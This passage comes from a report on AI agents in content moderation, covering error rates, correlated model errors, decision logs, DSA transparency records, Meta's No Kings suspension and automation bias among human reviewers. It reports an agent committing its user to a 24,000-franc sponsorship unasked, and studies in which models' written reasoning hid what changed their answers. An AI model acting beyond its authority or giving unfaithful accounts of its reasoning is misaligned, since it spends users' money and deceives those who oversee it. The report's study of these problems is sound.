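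The comparison with people also leaves out Meta's older software. When the New York Times asked about five wrongly banned accounts, Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned them all. That may be a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't help the owners, who need to know how often Meta as a whole gets such decisions wrong.

### How models compare with people and with each other

Independent studies make Meta's claim believable for some kinds of content. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on English text posts from Bluesky. The rudeness test used 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled ones, and two of the researchers also judged each post. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of the posts, about as often as the human judges agreed with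 one another (83% to 92%).

The models did worse on more dangerous content. When all the human judges agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts but a much smaller share of the threats and intolerant posts. A platform would probably prefer the reverse, since a missed threat does more damage than a missed insult. The models hardly ever flagged a harmless post as threatening or intolerant. About 40% of the posts in the sample were rude, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

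Results are worse in tests closer to ordinary traffic. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, the best model caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags but caught only 12% of the violations. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, rated 1.25 million comments on news articles. It flagged 22.3% of them, with a detection rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 19%. Those rates imply that people had judged under 8% of the comments toxic, and that only about 22% of Haiku's flags were right. Haiku used its own idea of toxicity, so a platform could improve on these results by adjusting the threshold or supplying a detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules roughly halved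 how often models flagged posts.

Different systems can also score the same sentence very differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences that combined 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. The average hate score ranged from 0.51 with Google's Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation tool. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. The systems tested are now old. Each company may also mean something different by a score, so some of the gap would disappear if each platform chose its own threshold. But one threshold per system could not remove all of it, because the gaps varied from group to group.

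Error rates also vary across languages and communities. Tonneau and colleagues found especially poor performance in non-European languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, on which the models' results varied widely by language. The collection's creators also noted that some places had suffered from both a lack of moderation and censorship by keyword. Most safety tests don't cover people who mix two languages in one sentence, as many Hindi and English speakers do.

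Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause a similar problem within English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared models' judgments of such language with those of human annotators. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even models that could often identify reclaimed use tended to treat it as hateful, so a rule meant to protect a group can silence its members.

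### When every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand human moderators don't all make the same mistakes. If one of them thinks low prices prove a scam, she may wrongly ban the few sellers of cheap repaired phones she reviews. If the platform replaces all thousand with one model that treats low prices the same way, everyone who sells such phones can lose their account, even if the model's average error rate is lower than the moderators'.

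The same thing can happen across companies. Suppose three marketplaces each wrongly reject 5% of honest sellers. If their mistakes are independent, one honest seller in 8,000 is shut out of all three, but if they all use the same model and so make the same mistakes, one in 20 is.

Buying agents from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

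Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been weak candidates, so the 20% may not all be error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions.

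Neither study tested moderation, and Fasching and Lelkes' results show that moderation systems can differ a lot. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models may agree because some questions are easy and others are hard for everyone. The reason models agree matters when deciding whether developers are at fault, but a seller whom every marketplace rejects is shut out whatever the reason.

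Shared errors are also hard to detect. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a platform's automated system, auditors and appeal reviewers may all misread a policy in the same way. The audit then overstates precision and few appeals succeed, so the platform's figures look good. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise online, and the company tests new systems against its experienced reviewers. If those reviewers have always misjudged reclaimed slurs, a model that makes the same mistakes will pass the test.

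When a platform uses a single model, it can correct a mistake everywhere once someone finds it and search old cases for other victims, which is far easier than retraining a thousand people. So a platform that relies on one model should put more effort into finding mistakes quickly than a platform with many independent reviewers.

### Which standard?

The easiest standard to defend is that an agent should be at least as good as the average person who did the job before. Meta applies a version of this standard by requiring new systems to beat its current methods. The standard is a sensible minimum, but a platform can lower it by overworking its reviewers or training them badly. This minimum can be very low. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, about 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, and Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than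 harmless ones.

A competent specialist with enough time is a better benchmark. For the stopped rent payment, that would be an analyst who checked the landlord's date of birth against the sanctions list. This standard doesn't fall when a company cuts staff, and it resembles the reasonable care that the law expects of professionals. But specialists disagree. When two models reached different decisions about Bluesky posts, two researchers from the study by Majumdar and colleagues judged which decision was better, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.27). A fair test would probably count a decision as an error only if hardly any competent specialist would have made it.

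Holding agents to the level of the best available system would stop companies from keeping bad tools because they are cheap. On Bluesky's random posts, the top-scoring model got 0.60 on $F_1$, which weights precision and detection rate equally, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored 0.52. But nearly half of the top-scoring model's flags were wrong, while Bluesky's system made no wrong flags in that sample, so someone who mainly fears wrongful removal would call Bluesky's system the best. Requiring every platform to use the top-scoring model would also spread its mistakes to all of them. Such a requirement seems unnecessary. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers about the same person.

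The last candidate is a fixed cap on serious errors. Agarwal and colleagues describe an "error budget", the share of removals that a platform declares, before seeing the results, it will allow to be wrong. Outsiders could then show that a platform had missed its own target, for example when successful appeals alone exceeded the budget. The DSA makes platforms report precision and detection rates, but doesn't make them commit to a target in advance. Testing before use has a precedent in self-driving vehicles, where regulation tends to focus on testing and certification, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

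A cap on errors has to cover missed dangers as well as wrong flags. A percentage alone is not enough, since 99% precision on a million removals still means 10,000 wrong ones. Rare errors are also hard to measure. If a tester checks $n$ random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that an agent wrongly closes fewer than one account in 100,000, a tester would therefore need to check about 300,000 cases and find no errors. If OpenAI checked 200 police referrals and found all of them justified, it could only conclude that fewer than about 1.5% of referrals were wrong.

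Despite these problems, a cap seems the best standard for actions that are hard to undo, such as closing a business account or reporting someone to the police, because it lets platforms promise people a level of accuracy that doesn't depend on how bad the previous system was. Specialists should decide what counts as an error. For hiding spam comments, beating the average reviewer is probably enough. Whatever the standard, platforms should meet it separately for each language and for the groups most at risk, so that good results in English don't hide bad ones in Arabic. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends evaluating automated moderation this way.

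Meta says every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks" before it makes real decisions, but gives no figures. Angie Nixon therefore can't tell whether the system that suspended her campaign page fell short of Meta's standard or met one that allows such mistakes.

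## The records and reasons an agent leaves behind

Nixon would need the record of her own case to find out which it was, because error rates only describe an agent's decisions overall. Resolving a dispute about one decision depends on the records the platform kept at the time.

### What a record has to contain

Eight items are enough to reconstruct most decisions. The table shows an invented record for the phone seller and, for each item, the question nobody could answer if the platform had not kept it.

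| Item | Entry in the record | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content seen | Copies of her 14 listings and two buyers' complaints | Did the agent read what she actually wrote? |
| Rule version | Fraud policy as of 1 February | Did she break the rule in force that day? |
| Model version | Name, release and settings of the model | Does the platform still use the system that made the mistake? |
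| Instructions | "Treat prices far below average as a sign of fraud" | Did the mistake start with the model or with the staff who wrote its prompt? |
| Tool calls | One search: average price of the same phones, $300 | What did the agent check, and what did it fail to check? |
| Output | "Scam, 70%. Prices are 60% below average" | How sure was the agent, and what reason did it give? |
| Action taken | Account closed at 09:13, notice sent at 09:20 | What happened to her, and when? |
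| Human step | None | Did anyone look at the case before the closure? |

The tool calls would help her most. The output looks reasonable and its figure is true, but only the list of searches shows that the agent never looked up the price of repaired phones.

Most of these entries have to be copies, because a link to a listing is useless once the seller edits it, and the same price search will return a different average next month. The model is harder to preserve. If the platform rents it from a developer, the developer may have withdrawn it a year later, and then nobody can rerun the case. If nobody checked the case, the last row has to contain "none", because a blank could also mean that somebody checked it and forgot to write it down.

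Companies that use agents want a ninth item, the agent's permissions. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance. One who worked in healthcare explained that if an employee with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them, the colleague can read the records through the agent. In the phone seller's case, the permissions would show whether the agent could also read her private messages. Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives, of whom 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products, and their survey did not measure what records the executives' companies keep.

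A good log can also show where an agent strayed from its task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat the interaction log as their main evidence. It discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show whether the agent had proposed the sponsorship to him before agreeing to it.

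The obvious weakness is that the deployer writes and stores the log that others will use to judge it. As a partial remedy, the deployer can send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as soon as the agent acts. The outside body learns nothing about the case from the fingerprint, but can later tell if someone has changed the record. This doesn't help if the deployer left something out from the start.

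### A log, a justification and a cause

When the phone seller asks why she lost her account, she could be asking for a log, a justification or a causal explanation. The log records that the agent read 14 listings, ran one search and closed the account. A justification is an argument that those facts break a rule, here the ban on scams. A causal explanation identifies what in the input caused the model's verdict, which might be the prices, her foreign name or her awkward English.

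Any one of these can be in order when the others are not. A complete log can record an unjustified closure. Even when the justification is sound, the model's decision may have been based on her name. The platform has then closed a scammer's account for a bad reason and will presumably close honest people's accounts for the same reason.

The specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued "decision traces" above plain logs of inputs and outputs. A decision trace contains the agent's tool calls and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Elsayed and Jones call these traces a gold mine for debugging because they show the steps by which the agent reached its decision. The tool calls do show such steps, since ordinary software records them no matter what the model writes. But the chain of thought is itself text written by the model, and experiments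 are needed to test whether it describes the real steps.

### Whether stated reasons are true

In the usual experiment, researchers introduce something to influence a model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased the prompts, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and their explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the suggestion.

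Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the model's reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

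The percentages shouldn't be applied to the agents that platforms use now, because both models date from early 2025 and answering quiz questions is very different from closing accounts. A model that leaves out a hint may also be truthful about everything else. But the experiments show that a fluent and relevant explanation can omit the decisive factor, so it can't be treated as proof of the cause. Reed and colleagues go further, writing that a model's account of its reasoning "has no necessary connection with the truth" and that reliable information about how and why an AI reached its decision is not available. Yao doesn't expect courts to find the cause by looking inside the model either, because research on reading neural networks' internal workings is not yet reliable enough to serve as evidence.

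Reed and colleagues go a little too far, because a platform with a complete record can rerun the case with different facts. Suppose it runs the phone seller's case unchanged 100 times and the agent closes the account in 90 of them. The runs can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If the platform then changes her prices to normal ones and gets 88 closures, the prices hardly mattered, whatever reason the agent wrote down. If giving her a more common name reduces closures to 30, the platform has found a problem it needs to fix. Such a test is much better evidence than the agent's own account, although it can only check factors that somebody thought of changing and may miss those that matter only in combination.

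A stated reason is useful even if it did not cause the decision. The seller can rebut "prices 60% below average" with her repair receipts. A reviewer can check whether the policy allows closure on that ground. An auditor can collect the reasons from 1,000 closures and look for sellers with equally low prices whom the agent left alone. Judges' written reasons work in a similar way, since an appeal court examines whether they support the ruling, not what the judge was thinking. Stated reasons are not enough when the complaint is about the hidden cause, as with discrimination, so someone who suspects that the agent reacted to her name needs the rerun.

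### The DSA's statement of reasons

EU law already requires a short record for each decision. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a service that restricts someone's content or account must give that person a "clear and specific statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents:

- the restriction, and where relevant the territory it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on
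- whether it used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how to seek redress, which includes the right to complain about the decision

Of the eight items above, the statement covers the action, the rule and some of the facts. It need not name the model or reproduce the instructions and tool calls. The phone seller would learn that a machine was involved and that low prices counted against her, but not that the agent never searched for repaired phones. The duty to provide a statement also has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which roughly means spam, so an honest seller whom the agent mistakes for a spammer could lose her account without an explanation.

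Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Before that, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains, outsiders mostly had totals covering six months or more and could see little of individual decisions. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes the database's main fields, which include the type of content, the action taken and two entries on automation. One records whether automated means found the content, and the other whether the decision was not, partially or fully automated. "Fully automated" would cover both a banned-word list and an agent that investigated for 20 minutes.

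*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed the 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. It found widespread inconsistencies, most of all for X, both within the data and between the data and the platforms' own transparency reports. The entries on automation, which matter most for monitoring agents, were among the least reliable. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), X reported no automated decisions to the database, although its transparency reports described some. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database.

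*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, or more than 6 million a day, and found that the early concerns about transparency persisted. It tested whether platforms had changed their moderation around that June's European Parliament elections. The statements showed no significant change, but the researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing or the structure of the database had hidden what they did. Earlier work it cites found that platforms met the formal requirements but left out many optional details. Other researchers have had to use language models to work out which clause of a platform's terms a statement refers to.

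Standard templates for the separate transparency reports have applied since July 2025, but a common format doesn't make the contents believable. Facebook's claim of 100% accuracy, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, covers the months after the templates took effect. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss data quality and inconsistencies in both systems, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

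Stricter checks on the forms can fix some of this, but the records have a deeper limit because the platforms describe their own decisions and the public never sees the content. A researcher can notice that X's two sets of figures disagree, but can't tell from a statement marked "scam" whether the seller was running one.

### The No Kings suspension

Meta says a network security system suspended the No Kings account on 17 October 2026 in response to a burst of requests. If so, the suspension should have been easy to explain, because the log would show which count exceeded which limit, and nobody would have to guess at a language model's reasons. Yet Meta changed its explanation overnight, first blaming heavy posting and then a Claude tool.

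Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, at first said the heavy posting came "in the lead up to" the day of action. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports the coalition's reply that it had posted only a handful of times in the 24 hours before the suspension. In Stone's second version, the Claude tool had been reading Instagram at about four times the normal rate, in bursts on 17 October itself. The two versions therefore differ on what the account did and when.

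They may not flatly contradict each other. IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) reports Stone as saying that reading was the main trigger, which leaves room for others. But Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that he didn't say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or what it was doing in connection with the account.

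One line of the log would probably show which of the two versions is correct, if it recorded the rule that fired, the activity counted, the limit and the period the limit covered. A second line showing which login or connected app sent the requests would establish whether someone at the coalition was using the tool.

The restoration is also in dispute. Meta says an automated review cleared the account about an hour later. The No Kings Coalition (2026), in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, says the page came back at 3:03 pm, about an hour and a half after it vanished, and "only after intense public backlash". The recorded time of the review and the entry for any human step would show whether the system corrected itself or someone at Meta intervened in response to the backlash. The coalition gives 5:41 pm in its letter as the time administrators got back in, but Business Standard reports that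 the coalition said 5:33.

Critics also suspected political pressure. Five Democratic senators asked whether a human or an automated process had removed the account, and whether Meta had discussed the protests with the Trump administration. Their letter did not establish that the administration had any part in the removal. The log of the case could show that no employee removed the account by hand on 17 October, but an employee could have tightened the limit the week before. Ruling that out would require the history of changes to the rule, with names and dates, and the list of accounts exempt from automatic action. The Oversight Board asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which can guarantee important civic groups a human review before a severe penalty.

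The record of one case also cannot show whether Meta applied the limit even-handedly. An investigator would have to find the other accounts that exceeded the same limit that month and check how many Meta suspended. If it suspended nearly all of them, whatever their politics, the technical explanation would look credible.

The coalition's letter came closest to asking for the right evidence. It asked which actions had broken which policies, whether Meta would release the enforcement logs, and how far AI agents were involved in building, monitoring or running the automated systems. Nguyen (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* that Oregon's attorney general and 13 others also pressed Meta and said the public was owed a clear account of what went wrong.

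If the DSA had applied, Meta would have owed the coalition a statement of reasons when it imposed the suspension, before Stone posted anything. That would at least have committed the company to one explanation early. But the statement might have contained little detail. A notice that gave "account integrity" as the reason, like Nixon's, would have been consistent with both of Stone's explanations.

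### Privacy and gaming

Platforms have two serious reasons not to publish records like these. The first is privacy. The log that would settle the No Kings dispute might also identify the volunteer who ran the Claude tool, and publishing it would expose that person to the coalition's opponents.

An investigator who wants to know why an agent missed a threat needs a record of its decision to do nothing. But an agent makes millions of such decisions about people who have done nothing wrong, and keeping all the records would amount to a permanent archive of private conversations. A random sample, deleted after some months, would be enough to estimate how often the agent misses threats, although it would usually not include the case that later ends in violence.

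The second reason is gaming. If a marketplace announces that it investigates prices 60% below average, scammers will charge 50% below. This objection is strong for indirect signs of wrongdoing, such as prices or request rates, because a scammer can raise his prices and keep scamming. It is weak for the rules themselves, because someone who learns exactly which slurs a platform bans, and stops using them, has done roughly what the platform wanted.

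It is also a stronger argument against publishing a limit in advance than against explaining a past decision to the person concerned. For example, bot operators would like to know about request rates, yet Stone said publicly on X what kind of activity had set off Meta's system and that it had run at about four times the usual volume. Meta would now have a hard time arguing that the coalition shouldn't be allowed to see the entry he was describing.

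Both objections are mostly about who sees the record, so different people should see different amounts of it. The affected person should get the facts, the rule, the role of automation and any evidence that doesn't expose someone else. A court, regulator or appeal body should get everything, in confidence. The public can have totals and a sample of cases with the names removed. Some affected people will have to rely entirely on these bodies. Banks, for example, generally aren't allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report about them.

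Confidential disclosure works only if the body receiving it can tell when something is missing. Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treated content about each presidential candidate. Wallace reports that the electoral prosecutor's office told the court Meta had not fully complied.

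## Human review of the agent's decisions

The phone seller's record lists "none" for the human step. An obvious remedy is to add a human reviewer. Their chance of saving her account would have depended on when they saw the case, what their screen showed and how many other cases were waiting.

### Where a person can step in

The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action beforehand, as OpenAI does for police referrals. A platform can also have people review only the cases its agent is unsure about, check a random sample of decisions afterwards, or watch the overall figures.

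| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | What the reviewer cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | One proposed action and the agent's evidence for it | That action, before it does any harm | Dangers that the agent never flagged |
| Review of uncertain cases | Cases in which the agent had low confidence | Those cases, usually before the agent acts | Mistakes that the agent made confidently |
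| Random sampling afterwards | A small share of finished decisions | Those decisions, and later the agent's instructions | Most individual mistakes, and rare kinds of mistake |
| Supervision of aggregate figures | Totals, such as suspensions per day or successful appeals | The threshold, the instructions, or whether the agent runs at all | Single mistakes, and steady errors that never move the totals |

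Requiring a human to approve the agent's action beforehand would have protected the phone seller best, if the reviewer saw her listings. A reviewer who saw only the agent's summary, that her prices were 60% below average, would have found nothing wrong with it.

Reviewing only uncertain cases takes much less work than reviewing every case. Kath and colleagues describe a system in which the model settles easy cases quickly and sets out reasons to help a human expert when a case depends on culture or ambiguous intent. In response to a US government consultation, Microsoft similarly recommended escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

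The agent was 70% sure that the phone seller was a scammer, so a person would have reviewed her case if the platform sent every case below 80% to human review. If the same bad price comparison had made the agent 95% sure, nobody would have reviewed it under that rule. Microsoft's second criterion would still require a review, because closing a business account is a serious step however confident the agent is.

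People who supervise the agent through totals can make the biggest changes to it, but they see the least of its individual decisions. A tenfold jump in suspensions would alarm them, but the suspension of Angie Nixon's page would not have visibly changed the totals.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an agent raises one million flags a day and a person spends one minute on each. If a reviewer has six productive hours a day, or 360 minutes, the platform needs

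$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{360} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ reviewers}$$

at work every day. With a five-day week, that means about 3,900 on the payroll, before holidays and sickness. One minute is enough to read a post but not to find out what repaired phones sell for. At five minutes a flag, the platform needs about 13,900 reviewers a day. If the agent passes on only the 5% of flags it is least sure of, about 700 people can give each one five minutes.

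Banks have a similar problem. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours. A shortage of reviewers can also be hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure, because people keep approving requests after they have stopped thinking about them.

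Meta employees described such a shortage to the Guardian in an article of 25 November 2026, saying that mass layoffs had severely affected the staff who review content. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Dupré reports that an employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. Meta replied that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, that users can appeal and that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless. The statement Dupré quotes does not address team size.

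One employee said that some teams had lost "half or two-thirds" of their staff, but the time reviewers have for each case also depends on the number of cases. If language models have taken over half of the review requests, a team that lost half its staff has as much time per case as before, and a team that lost two-thirds has a third less. But the cases left for people are probably harder and need more time. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta expects the change to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its motive is quality.

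Takedowns have increased too, at least by one count. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group can count only the cases it hears about, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

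Adding reviewers would have benefits, but it would also expose more people to traumatic material. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who points out that critics object both when people have to look at such material all day and when AI takes over the job.

### What a random sample can find

Checking 1,000 of the day's million flags takes only three reviewers. If they find 20 wrong flags, the true share of wrong flags is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, or 13,000 to 31,000 that day. But the platform can correct only those 20 unless it can search for similar cases.

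The sample usually misses rare problems. If the agent mistakes 100 sellers of repaired phones for scammers each day, that is one flag in 10,000, and the sample has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Changes are also hard to spot. If an update doubles the share of wrong flags from 1% to 2%, reviewers will find about 20 instead of about 10, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

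To find dangerous posts that the agent missed, the platform has to sample the posts that the agent didn't flag. In the earlier example of 100 million posts, about one in 2,000 of the unflagged posts broke the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain no violations about 60% of the time. Sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold would find more violations but still miss threats that the agent scored as harmless.

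### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Even reviewers with enough time may approve whatever the agent proposes. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and its size depends on the kind of mistake.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted. The 31% is more worrying for a platform, because moderation mostly consists of applying rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75. Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

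Beck and colleagues also made half the participants type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and was no less accurate overall. So if overruling an agent takes a written explanation and agreeing takes one click, reviewers will probably agree more often, including when the agent is wrong.

Wrong AI advice misleads expert reviewers less often than novices, but still too often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were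 79.7% and 19.8%. An advice system that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, so these figures don't carry over directly to a hospital or a platform.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also give reviewers less to comment on.

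Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told the US consultation that "approval fatigue" is a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also erodes the skills that supervision requires, because people get less practice at the task themselves. For example, a moderator who has spent a year approving an agent's decisions may no longer be good at moderating content herself.

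Making an agent more accurate can worsen automation bias among its reviewers, because they have little reason to stay alert for errors when it is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

People can also err by overruling good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that used both. The researchers told them which kind they had. Participants followed the discriminatory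 AI as readily as the fair one. They also overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred, and most would have earned more by following the advice. On a platform, a human reviewer might fail to notice that an agent is closing accounts because of foreign names, and might add her own prejudices.

### When review makes decisions better

Whether review helps depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on the reviewer. Let $e$ be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and $o$ the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

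$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o$$

A reviewer who corrects half of the agent's mistakes and overturns 5% of its right decisions reduces the total number of errors only when the agent is wrong in more than about 9% of the cases she reviews. In the earlier example, more than half of the 947,500 flags were wrong, so such reviewers would restore almost 250,000 harmless posts and 22,500 violations. If the agent were right 99% of the time, they would fix 500 mistakes in every 100,000 decisions and introduce 4,950.

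This is a good argument for sending uncertain cases to human reviewers, since the agent's mistakes should be concentrated there. However, it treats wrongful closures and missed scams as equally harmful. If a wrongful closure does 20 times as much harm, the same reviewer is worth having even when the agent is right 99% of the time.

Beck and colleagues' participants were right about two-thirds of the time, well above the 43% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards their scores were wrong.

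Professionals doing their own work appear to resist automation bias better than the laboratory results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. In a trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, though they could still have accepted an occasional wrong suggestion.

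Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but the comparison can't show that their courses caused the difference.

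*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight that fit these results. Reviewers must know they may overrule the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, and see its confidence and main reasons when they decide. Overruling it must not hurt their careers, as it would if a manager judged them by the number of cases they closed. A platform can test whether this works by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and measuring $c$ and $o$ for each team.

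### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies then do harm, because they make a flawed system seem safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. A platform whose agent mistakes reclaimed slurs for hate speech could defend the agent by pointing out that a person approves every ban, even if the reviewers approve almost everything. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a say before the system goes into use.

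Those front-line staff can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. The operator was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task people are known to do badly.

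A moderator with one minute per case and only the agent's summary to go on is in a similar position. If she approves the closure of the phone seller's account, the log will contain her name. For the log to be fair to her, it should also record how long she had, what her screen showed and how many cases she handled that day.

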